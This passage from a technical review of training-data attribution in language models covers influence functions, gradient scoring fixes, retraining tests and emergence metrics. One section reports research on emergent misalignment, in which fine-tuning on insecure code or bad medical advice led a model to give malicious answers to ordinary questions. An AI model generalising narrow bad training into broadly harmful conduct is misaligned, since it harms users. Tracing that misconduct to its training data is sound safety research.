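| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | **30.3%** |

These results are much better than the early warning suggests, and correcting for curvature with K-FAC helped on every pattern. But the highest figure, 86 per cent for quantifiers, is based on only 69 of 1,000 sentence pairs. The model answered most of the others correctly even when trained on data filtered to remove the pattern, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences or because the pattern is easy to learn.

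The percentages are also hard to compare across patterns, because "there are" is common in ordinary text, while questions that begin with "which" and a noun are rare. Half of the top ten for question order may therefore be a stronger result than 86 per cent for quantifiers.

Facts were harder to trace. The test questions asked for facts such as the capital of Poland. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mention both parts of a fact and many that mention only one. At most 35 per cent of the top ten results mentioned both parts for a model trained on a general corpus, and at most 26 per cent for one trained on Wikipedia.

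Only 261 of the 3,221 facts supported by at least ten Wikipedia sentences reached the final step, which was limited to facts that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 points. The filtered model also got some facts right that the full model got wrong. For example, "Warsaw" no longer competed with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic once it was removed from the corpus.

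A method could also find sentences with the right pattern just because they resemble the question. To see how far the scores depend on learning, Sindlinger and colleagues compared questions the model had learned to answer from the removed sentences with questions it hadn't. Precision was nearly always higher for the learned questions, as expected if the scores trace learning. But the gap was small for reflexive pronouns and question order, so resemblance may explain much of the success there.

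### Indirect evidence among the misses

Many of the top-ranked sentences that lacked the target pattern were still related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", an influential sentence might be "The boy hurt his knee", which also links a pronoun to a male subject. For negative polarity, the list included sentences with a negation but no word like "anymore", and vice versa.

The retraining showed that these partial matches were not enough by themselves. Sentences like "The boy hurt his knee" stayed in the filtered corpus, yet the model trained on it fell to chance on reflexive pronouns. Such sentences may still have helped a model that also saw reflexives.

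Partial matches were even more common for facts. In the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences that K-FAC found mentioned just one part of the fact, such as Paris without France, and only 19 per cent mentioned both. The filter removed some of the one-part sentences before retraining because the name in them was rare enough. These sentences count as misses, although the model may have needed them.

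Other high scores were side effects of the method. About a fifth of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short sentence. This is less of a problem in a search for few-shot ability, where many sequences have the same fixed length, but a boilerplate sequence could benefit similarly if only a few of its tokens produce a substantial gradient.

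### A condition that few-shot ability may fail

The test works only for certain properties. Sindlinger and colleagues require that a filter can separate the sentences with the property from the rest, and that the property comes from specific examples rather than from interactions among them. They call this an idealisation and chose grammatical patterns that plausibly come close to it. Even for facts, which seem to belong to particular sentences, removing those sentences usually made little difference.

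Few-shot ability may fail both parts of the condition. No known filter can pick out the documents from which a model learns to use demonstrations. The ability could also depend on combinations of documents. Suppose that a model learns to keep track of the previous token from one kind of text and to copy it from another, and that few-shot accuracy rises by 10 points only if the model learns both. Removing either kind of text then lowers accuracy by 10 points, and so does removing both. An influence function adds the effects of separate documents, so it would predict a 20-point drop from removing both.

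Good results on reflexive pronouns or capital cities show that a method can find a source when one exists, but they don't guarantee that it will work for few-shot ability.

### Invented facts in more and more documents

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, invented facts so that they would know which documents had taught them to the model. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on synthetic documents. Some taught new functions that each always return the same value, and others taught rules for sending objects to queues, for example that a vehicle goes to a different queue if it has stalled. The test questions used wording that did not appear in any of the documents about the fact being tested.

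The benchmark lets researchers change one feature of the data at a time. The most important is redundancy, which Yu and colleagues varied by writing between 1 and 50 differently worded documents for each fact. With N documents per fact, they measured recall as the share of those documents that ranked in the top N.

Redundancy sharply reduced recall for the 50 invented functions. The recall of TRAK, which compresses gradients and corrects for curvature much as TrackStar does, fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient methods never rose above 0.35. With 50 facts, a random ranking would score 0.02 at every level of redundancy, so a change in the chance level doesn't explain the drop.

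Distractors are documents that copy the format of the question but concern a different function. Adding them cut TRAK's recall to almost nothing and lowered EK-FAC's. On the queue rules, no gradient method scored above 0.32, even without distractors. Increasing the number of facts had a much smaller effect than adding distractors.

Representation similarity, which had worked very well for Li and colleagues, performed poorly in every setting, probably because the questions no longer resembled the documents in format. In the earlier test, the query was a harmful question and the training data contained other harmful questions, so similarity alone was enough to find them.

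### Word matching as a baseline

BM25, a text-search formula based on shared words, performed well throughout the tests on invented facts, even with 50 documents per fact. It uses no gradients or other information about the model. But each invented function has a unique name that appears in the question and in every document about it, so a word search was almost certain to find those documents.

The same caution applies to BM25's best result on grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues report that it found reflexive pronouns with perfect precision, compared with 30 per cent for K-FAC. But they had identified the sentences by their pronouns, and the two sentences in a test pair differ only in the pronoun. Subtraction cancels the words the pair shares, so BM25 is only searching for "himself". BM25 matched the best gradient method on question order and did worse on quantifiers, negative polarity and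 facts. It did worse on facts partly because the same subtraction left only the name of the answer to search for.

Results from other studies conflict too. Yu and colleagues note that BM25 beat gradient methods on some earlier benchmarks and lost to them on others, and that the benchmarks differed in too many ways to tell why.

A word search would be a poor guide to the sources of few-shot ability, however well it does on these tests. Given the headline prompt, it would return articles about chipmakers and the Senate. Those articles may have taught the model about the subject, but Han and colleagues found no sign that the helpful sequences they identified resembled the tasks. A gradient method is worth the computation only if it finds sources that share little wording with the query, and most of these benchmarks don't test for that.

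### How a few telling tokens get lost

Yu and colleagues traced the failures to what they call dilution. A document's score combines contributions from all its tokens, but only a few tokens express the fact, and the rest add noise.

The ordinary loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token the probability p, the gradient of the loss −log p is −∇p/p. The negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], has the gradient −∇p/[p(1 − p)]. The two point in the same direction but differ in length:

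∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)]).

The factor 1 − p shrinks the gradients of copied tokens in a fully trained model, and it also shrinks the gradients of the tokens that convey a fact the model has learned well. This may be part of why redundancy hurts attribution, since a model should be more confident about a fact after training on 50 documents that state it than after training on one.

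The remedy is to use log-odds gradients for the training documents, which removes the factor 1 − p, and to average only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, such as the top ten.

For example, suppose that one token in a 100-token document states the answer. The model gives this token a probability of 0.99 and each of the others 0.50. With log-odds, the answer token contributes 1, and the other 99 each contribute 0.1 in a random direction, which typically adds up to about 1. The ordinary loss multiplies the answer token's contribution by 0.01 and the others' by 0.50, so the answer token contributes 0.01 and the others together contribute about 0.50.

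| How the document is scored | Telling token | Noise from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, all tokens | 0.01 | about 0.5 |
| Ordinary loss, highest token only | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Log-odds, all tokens | 1 | about 1 |
| Log-odds, highest token only | 1 | 0.1 |

Only the last method makes the informative token stand out clearly. In a test on the invented functions with 50 documents per fact and distractors, the plain gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds instead raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across all settings, the combination improved the average recall of six methods by amounts ranging from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the dot product.

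Because the benchmark used very short clues, Yu and colleagues checked whether the sharp improvement held on an existing set of real facts. They removed the documents that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. A larger drop in accuracy means that the method had found documents that mattered more. When they removed the most documents, using log-odds increased the drop from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK. Using log-odds and choosing the top tokens increased it from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC and from 7 to 23 per cent for the dot product. Choosing the top tokens made little difference here, so log-odds seems to be the more general improvement.

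In this test, log-odds gradients were better than gradients of the ordinary loss at finding the documents whose removal from training mattered. They are somewhat less accurate about the next training step, because training uses the ordinary loss and the model would learn little more from a document it already predicts well. But the model may predict that document well because it learned from it earlier.

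Dilution could also have affected the search in OPT, where each score covered 8,192 tokens. Repeating that search with log-odds gradients on single sequences would show whether repetitive documents then rank highest.

### Queries that return generic matches

Changing how documents are scored doesn't help if the query measures the wrong thing. The loss on one answer depends on its wording, length and subject as well as on the behaviour of interest, so a search can match documents on any of these. Sindlinger and colleagues found that for negative polarity and reflexive pronouns, the loss on the correct sentence alone did not bring up the right pattern, so they had to subtract the score for the incorrect sentence.

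Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss with a measurement inside the model. They choose a direction v in the activations of one layer that represents a concept, such as malice, and measure how strongly the model's activations a(x) point that way on a test input:

f(x) = v · a(x).

A training example ranks highly if more weight on it would make the concept more active.

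Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Of their four datasets, one contained bad medical advice and another insecure code, each mixed with an equal amount of harmless data. They removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained Qwen2.5-7B, and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were. The removal substantially reduced the ratings on all four datasets. The concept-based query worked best, but the ordinary influence function also worked, and they describe the overall performance of the two approaches as comparable.

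Tracing malicious replies to ordinary questions back to insecure code is closer to the few-shot problem than tracing facts is, because the code and the replies share neither wording nor subject. The result suggests that gradients can trace a general behaviour to text that looks unrelated. The case was still easy in other ways, because half of the examples were bad, they came at the very end of training, and earlier research had already found a direction for the trait.

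The nearest equivalent for few-shot ability is a function vector, which is also a direction in a model's activations. But each function vector represents a particular task, such as naming a country's capital. A search would have to combine many of them to find documents that support the use of demonstrations in general rather than a single task.

### Whether methods agree

When the right answer isn't known, agreement between methods could be some reassurance. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods fell into four families, which compare gradients, a model's internal states, the output of a separate embedding model, or shared words.

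Scores from methods in the same family agreed moderately. Agreement between families was low and varied by task, though it was stable across models. It is therefore risky to replace a method that needs a lot of compute with a lighter one from another family.

Earlier studies had nevertheless found that methods from different families often do about equally well in practice. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that such methods agree on which of two documents matters more, even though their full rankings differ. But agreement on pairs is closely related to agreement on full rankings. Their pairwise test uses a single score difference to predict which document the other method prefers, so it can only predict the same order or the reverse. Two rankings with a Kendall correlation of 0.2 put 60 per cent of pairs in the same order, so a low correlation and modest agreement on pairs can be the same result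 on different scales.

Agreement among methods in the same family is also weak evidence of accuracy, because related methods can share an error. For example, all the gradient methods that use the ordinary loss would miss an informative token that the model predicts confidently.

### Whether scores predict the effect of acting on them

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction that an influence function actually makes, using abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. The researchers used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on the likelihood of 300 such refusals, and selected the top and bottom 2.5 per cent. One helpful example was a refusal to give the social security number of Alice from Wonderland.

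They then retrained four models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters with the selected examples either deleted or given double weight. If these examples encouraged abstention, deleting them should make a model abstain less often, and doubling their weight should make it abstain more. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were the opposite of what was expected. Other weights didn't reveal a steady relationship between weight and abstention either.

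Replacing the answers worked much better. When Luo and colleagues kept the selected questions but rewrote every answer as a refusal, abstention rose consistently, and more than when they rewrote random examples. Rewriting the answers to discourage refusals lowered abstention. The selected questions were evidently relevant to the behaviour, although the ranking was a poor guide to what the original examples had contributed.

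By contrast, removing highly ranked documents clearly lowered accuracy in the tests on facts, and Ruis and colleagues found a similar result for reading comprehension. The amount of data removed may explain the difference. Ruis and colleagues removed a quarter of the examples, whereas a model that loses 2.5 per cent can still learn when to refuse from many others. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also used different models and measures. If it is right, removing a few sources should have even less effect on an ability that has more of them.

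### What redundancy does to a score

A simple calculation shows why redundancy is a problem for any method that scores single documents. Suppose a group of documents together lowers the loss on a task by 1 nat, each document contributes equally, and every score has an independent error of about 0.01 nats.

| Documents in the group | Effect of each (nats) | Effect ÷ error, one document | Effect ÷ error, group average |
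|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 2 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |

With 1,000 documents, a single score is almost entirely noise, but the group's average is still informative. This fits the results on grammar, where sentences with the target pattern scored higher on average in most combinations of pattern, method and corpus size, even when few of them were in the top ten. Comparisons between broad kinds of text, such as code and news, should therefore be more reliable than a list of individual documents. However, the errors aren't really independent, so averaging won't remove a bias such as favouring short or garbled text.

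Redundancy can also make a ranked list look better than it is. If much of the corpus supports an ability, many of the top documents will support it even when the ranking is random. Of the four grammatical patterns, quantifiers after "there are" had the highest precision, and removing that pattern did the least harm.

Few-shot ability is probably supported by far more documents than the 50 used for each fact in the tests on invented facts. Part of this ability is copying, and so much ordinary text gives practice at it that there may be no clear line between documents that support copying and documents that don't.

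The training experiment by Şahin and colleagues could still supply a test with a known answer, because they identified every token that copying could have predicted. Researchers could score each training token's influence on the ordinary model's performance on a copying task, then check whether the highest-scoring tokens are the ones Şahin and colleagues identified. If tokens were ranked at random, about 32 per cent of those at the top would match.

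## Whether attributions hold across training runs

Two models trained on the same corpus end up different because their parameters start at random values and the training sequences arrive in a shuffled order. An attribution score comes from just one such model. Han and colleagues searched a single copy of OPT-6.7B, and Chen, Luo and Pan retrained their Pythia models with the original random seed, the number that fixes the starting values and the order. Yet the statement "this document taught the model to use demonstrations" seems to be about the document, so it should hold for any model trained on the same text.

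### The same corpus, different abilities

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues measured how much abilities vary between training runs. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each size, each starting from different random parameters. In one task, the prompt contained a string followed by all but the last token of the same string, and the model had to supply the missing token. For each version, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's top prediction.

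All ten versions with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million succeeded, but some of the smaller ones never did. The successful versions got there at widely different steps, with larger models earlier on average. The probability of the right token stayed very small, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, they recovered most of the improvement, so the main obstacle had apparently been learning where to attend.

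Each of these results comes from a single prompt, and the same model could begin to succeed on different prompts for the same task at different training steps. Accuracy averaged over many prompts would probably rise more gradually. Even small models could complete a repeated word, the simplest task for an induction head, early in training.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a similar effect on final performance. Near the size at which an ability emerges, models tend to cluster into those that can do the task and those that fail at it. The paper proposes that small models don't have enough capacity to learn every ability, so abilities compete for it, and the starting parameters and data order affect which ones develop.

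A single retraining is hard to interpret when only some models trained on the same corpus acquire an ability. Suppose 6 in 10 do. If someone removes a document, trains one new model and finds the ability missing, that is very weak evidence about the document, because 4 in 10 models lack the ability even when the document is included.

### One run, the average run or the whole spread

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes two questions. The usual one is how a newly trained model would behave, on average over random seeds, if the data were different. The other, which the paper calls single-model attribution, is how one particular model would have behaved if its data had been different but its starting parameters and data order had stayed the same.

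For the usual question, let f be the behaviour of a newly trained model and f̂ the prediction. The expected squared error is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f).

A better attribution method can reduce the first term but not the second, which comes from differences between random seeds. The second term is zero in single-model attribution because only the data change.

An average across training runs can also hide a large effect. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution, and study how removing data changes that distribution. The change could be measured by the difference in mean or variance, or by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other.

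For example, half of all runs might reach 90 per cent few-shot accuracy and the other half 10 per cent, while every run reaches 50 per cent without a certain group of documents. The mean is 50 per cent in both cases, so the group has no mean influence, but the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 40 points. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression experiment, where removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

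They also argue that leave-one-out retraining is valid but noisy. If few-shot accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds, each side of the comparison needs 8 × 5² / (effect)² runs for the effect to be twice its standard error. That means 8 runs with the documents and 8 without them for an effect of 5 points, 200 of each for 1 point, and 20,000 of each for 0.1 points. A single document in a large corpus would probably have an effect much smaller than 0.1 points.

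Influence functions could in principle avoid this retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, shifting each trained model by its influence-function estimate gives an approximate sample of the models that training without a given document would produce. But the proof assumes that training settles into a minimum, which pretraining doesn't do, and their main experiments used small regression tasks and images of handwritten digits.

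Abilities that appear abruptly are also harder to attribute. If removing some documents lowers the share of successful runs from 6 in 10 to 5 in 10, mean accuracy in the example falls by 8 points, although most runs hardly change. An estimate based on small shifts within each run would miss the few runs that switch from success to failure.

### Differentiating through the training run

MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom developed for single-model attribution, gives each training example a weight that multiplies its loss during training. The weight is normally 1, and 0 removes the example. Training is then one long calculation that leads from the weights to the query's loss, so the chain rule gives the derivative of that loss with respect to every weight:

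1. Compute the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters.
2. Go back one training step and work out how the weight of each example in that batch affected the query's loss through that step.
3. Convert the gradient into the query's sensitivity to the parameters as they stood before the step.
4. Repeat until the start of training, and add up the contributions of each example.

For plain gradient descent over T steps, an example z used at step s gets the score

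score(z, q) = η_s g_qᵀ (I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1} H_{s+1}) g_z,

where H_t is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step t. TracIn leaves out the factors in brackets, which describe what later training does to the change that z made. With one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later step multiplies the change by 0.8, so only about 1 per cent of it is left after 20 steps. With a curvature of −0.05, each step multiplies it by 1.005, and after 1,000 steps it is nearly 150 times as large.

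MAGIC differentiates through the optimiser the developers used and doesn't assume that training has converged. Its derivative is exact apart from rounding, but it gives only the slope of the query's loss when a training example has a weight of 1. Removing the example reduces its weight to 0. If the loss doesn't change linearly between those two weights, the predicted effect of removal will be wrong.

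Some training procedures are also so sensitive that a tiny change in a weight changes the slope drastically. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred steps of ordinary training before the attributed part can fix this, but the attribution then ignores the data from those steps.

The method takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it needs a new calculation for each query. An ability could still be treated as a single query, because the loss can be averaged over many few-shot prompts.

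### The linear datamodeling score

The usual test of such predictions is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove a random set of training examples, retrain, and record the change in the query's loss. They predict this change by summing the attribution scores of the removed examples. They repeat this for many sets and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and observed changes.

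For example, suppose that documents A, B, C and D have scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2:

| Documents removed | Predicted rise in loss | Observed rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A and D | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C and D | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The prediction has the middle two sets in the wrong order, which gives a score of 0.8. Perfect agreement would give 1, and random predictions would average 0. Only the order counts, so a method can do well even if all its predictions are too small.

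The score tests predictions about the average run if researchers average each retraining over several seeds, and predictions about one run if they keep the seed fixed, as Ilyas and Engstrom did. A method could score nearly 1 with a fixed seed and still poorly predict how the data would affect another run.

With the seed fixed and 1 per cent of the examples removed, MAGIC scored 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate when more data was removed. This experiment covered fine-tuning, which is much shorter than pretraining.

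### Errors that build up over training

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined why methods that follow the training run go wrong. They removed one example from a single step, reran the rest of training unchanged, and compared the result with the prediction. One large source of error was the optimiser. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Correcting the formula for AdamW raised the rank correlation with the true effects:

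| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. In tests on small image classifiers, this error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left after the removal. When very few steps were left, the corrected formula ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly.

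Deng and colleagues did not analyse MAGIC. It already accounts for the optimiser but relies on the same linear approximation, so similar errors are likely. These would be a serious problem for few-shot ability because Pythia's induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000, leaving about 142,000 steps for errors to build up.

### Learning arithmetic from scratch

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee et al.) tested MAGIC on small language models as they learned to solve two-step arithmetic problems, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3.

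They first tried to score the whole training run of a model with 86 million parameters. The calculation runs backwards through the 30,518 training steps, and the gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent at each one. At 0.5 per cent, it grows by a factor of about 10⁶⁶ over the full run, far more than standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent. As a result, 44.7 per cent of the training blocks had no usable score. These must be mainly blocks from early in training, which the calculation reaches last and which matter most for an ability that forms early.

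Limiting the gradient's size at each step gave every block a finite score, but the linear datamodeling scores were only 0.22 and 0.17 in runs with two different seeds. With 12 retrainings each, neither linear datamodeling score was distinguishable from chance. The limit also made the block scores no longer exact derivatives.

Short stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, trained each for 100 more steps, and scored only the blocks used in those steps. They tested each set of scores with 48 retrainings, each of which left out a random 1 per cent of the blocks.

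| Problems solved at the starting checkpoint (of 200) | Median linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 17 | 0.86 |
| 89 | 0.99 |
| 174 | 0.99 |

The full-run and short-window results come from models of different sizes, but short windows also worked in the smaller model. With 256 blocks per step, its scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 for 100-step windows, but dropped to 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Batch size also affected the scores, and the experiments don't fully separate its effect from the effect of window length.

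A plain dot product of gradients at the starting checkpoint scored only 0.21 and 0.13 on two of the larger model's windows, and about zero on four of the smaller model's. Its rankings still looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, so a plausible list of documents is poor evidence that the scores behind it are right.

Each of the accurate windows covers only about 0.1 per cent of the larger model's training, and accuracy changed by only a few problems within each one. The scores therefore explain small falls in loss, not the later jump in accuracy.

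Scoring only a window of training also leaves out earlier text that prepared the model. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one model on code and another on web text, neither of which contained arithmetic, then trained both on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model trained first on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the other solved 26. Scores for the arithmetic steps alone could not reveal that difference.

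### Single blocks and types of data

Rankings of single blocks didn't carry over to other runs. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in windows that differed only in batch size, optimiser or damping (here a small constant that keeps the optimiser's update smooth), and correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Across different seeds, they ranged from 0.00 to 0.08. Inaccurate scores probably don't explain this, because the rankings did predict the results of retraining within their own runs. A block's effect seems to depend heavily on the run.

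Suppose each block's score is the sum of a part common to all runs and an independent part specific to one run. If the scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.05, a single run's scores have a correlation of only about 0.22 with the average over all possible runs. Averaging ten runs would raise this to 0.59, and averaging a hundred would raise it to 0.92. Repeating the search with two or three seeds would therefore not produce a dependable list.

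Even within one run, the ranking depended on the problem. Scores for eight problems of the same kind had pairwise correlations of only 0.08 to 0.42. A ranking for one few-shot prompt may likewise not predict the ranking for another well.

Patterns by data type were much more stable. When the skill first appeared in the larger model, worked examples and single facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the top and bottom 5 per cent of blocks as in the training data, while web text was less than a quarter as common. Similar patterns appeared with other seeds and settings, but they weakened once the model had mastered the task.

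These patterns show which types of data have strong effects, but not which types help, because the same types dominate both ends of the ranking. The average score for each type was small and changed sign between windows. Finding out which types helped required deleting a whole type of data and training for longer. The failure without worked examples, described earlier, occurred with all three seeds. The model solved 0 of 200 problems each time, compared with an average of 148 after random removal. The smaller model also solved none without worked examples, against an average of 45 after random removal.

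That result is consistent across runs, though it may be partly because the worked examples match the test's format. The test also measures arithmetic rather than few-shot learning. When Lee and colleagues posed similar problems in plain English, their models solved at most 2 per cent of them, whether given four demonstrations or none.

The ten versions of each Pythia model would allow a comparable test for few-shot ability. Researchers could score the same sequences in every version, first at the same training step and then at the same stage in the formation of the relevant attention heads. An example's influence can change sign during training, so rankings might disagree only because one model develops later than another. If the rankings agreed at matching stages but not at matching steps, the disagreement would be due to timing. If they disagreed in both comparisons, the ranking of individual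 sequences would depend on the training run rather than the corpus.

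## Whether a few-shot ability can be attributed to individual documents at all

Rankings of individual training blocks change from run to run, while patterns by type of data are much more stable. The rankings may be unstable because the methods are too noisy to identify the responsible documents, or because few-shot ability comes from so much text that no individual documents are responsible for it.

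### Emergence and the choice of metric

The usual definition of an emergent ability doesn't rule out a source in particular documents, though the word "emergent" can suggest there is none. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Few-shot ability at a task meets this definition if accuracy stays near chance up to a certain model size and then rises well above it. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters.

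Data can still matter under this definition. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3 did little better than chance with 175 billion parameters, while Google's PaLM beat chance with 62 billion. They suggest better training data as one possible reason.

A jump in accuracy also need not mean a jump in what the model has learned. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, point out that many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

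accuracy ≈ p^L.

If a model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, its chance of getting a whole five-token answer right rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. A larger set of test questions also showed that even the smallest models were slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these jumps in accuracy aren't good evidence of emergent abilities, though they don't deny that language models can have them.

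Others think some of the jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a smooth metric can improve even when the model has learned nothing about the task. One such metric is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities, so lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, though neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

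Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, describes a threshold that doesn't depend on the metric. The task is to follow a chain such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?". Under simplified assumptions about attention, Muşat proves that a chain of D steps requires at least log₃(2D) layers, so a two-layer model cannot follow five steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

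### What a threshold hides

Attribution depends on the choice of metric, because an all-or-nothing score can credit one document with an effect that many produced. Suppose a model chooses between two labels, and the log-odds of the right one start at −0.32. Ten groups of documents each raise the log-odds by 0.05. After six groups, the log-odds are −0.02, and the answer is still wrong. The seventh raises them to 0.03, and the answer becomes right.

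If credit is based on accuracy on this question, the seventh group receives all of it and the other nine receive none, even though every group lowered the loss by between 0.023 and 0.029 nats. The groups were interchangeable, so any of them would have received all the credit if it had come seventh.

Averaging accuracy over many questions reduces the problem, because different questions cross the threshold at different times. But it helps little while nearly all the answers are still wrong, and *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* notes that accuracy near chance limits what attribution can find.

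A smooth loss makes small contributions visible, but the objection to the Brier score applies to it too. A document that only teaches the model that the answer is one of the two labels lowers the loss on the right answer without helping the model choose between them. Log-odds don't credit the document for this, because here they compare the right label's probability with the wrong one's.

### An argument that no document is responsible

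A smooth measure still leaves open whether such small contributions amount to responsibility. The case against can be set out in four steps:

1. Many documents support few-shot ability.
2. Without any one of them, the model would still have acquired the ability.
3. A document is responsible for an ability only if the model would have lacked the ability without it.
4. Therefore no document is responsible.

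The evidence for the first two premises is reasonable, though it mostly concerns copying. Ordinary text is full of repetition, and induction heads still developed in a small Pythia model when a random 95 per cent of the sequences in the period studied had no effect on training. Nobody has shown that a large model's few-shot ability is equally robust, and an unusual document could matter more than these experiments suggest.

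The third premise is the weakest. Suppose a motion needs five votes and receives nine. Removing any one vote would not have changed the result, so the premise implies that no voter was responsible for passing the motion. That can't be right, since the motion passed only because people voted for it. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than it needed.

A document passes a weaker test if it belongs to some group of documents that would have been enough to produce the ability, but not without that document. If nine people vote for a motion that needs five votes, each vote passes this test, because it could be one of five that carry the motion. But if 100,000 documents pass, the test gives no reason to single out any of them.

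#### Dividing the credit

Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, divide the credit instead of asking who made the difference. Imagine adding the documents to the corpus one at a time, in a random order, and training a model after each addition. A document's Shapley value is the average improvement when it joins, taken over all possible orders. For n documents it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

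where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out document i, |S| is the number of documents in the set, and v(S) is the ability of a model trained on it.

Suppose a model needs any two of documents A, B and C to acquire a few-shot ability. Leave-one-out effects are zero for all three, because removing one document still leaves two. Shapley values instead average each document's effect over every order in which the documents could be added. The second document added always completes the pair, and each document is second in two of the six orders, so each receives a third of the credit. Shapley values also avoid double counting. When two kinds of text raise accuracy by 10 points only in combination, the leave-one-out effects add up to 20 points, but the Shapley values are 5 points each.

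Shapley values are of limited use here because computing them exactly requires training a model on every subset of the corpus, which means over a million models for just 20 documents. They also average over tiny hypothetical corpora, and how much a document would help a model trained on only ten others has little to do with how much it helped OPT.

### Two cases with 100,000 documents

Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 equally useful documents. In the threshold case, the model acquires the ability if it trains on any 1,000 of them. In the gradual case, the loss on the task is n^(−0.5), where n is the number of useful documents the model trains on, so each additional document lowers the loss by less than the one before.

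| | Threshold case | Gradual case |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one document | No change | Loss rises by 0.000000016 |
| Remove 90% | No change | Loss rises by 0.0068 |
| Prediction for 90% from adding single effects | No change | Loss rises by 0.0014 |
| Remove 99.5% | Ability disappears | Loss rises by 0.042 |
| Equal share of the credit | 1/100,000 of the ability | About 0.00001 of loss |

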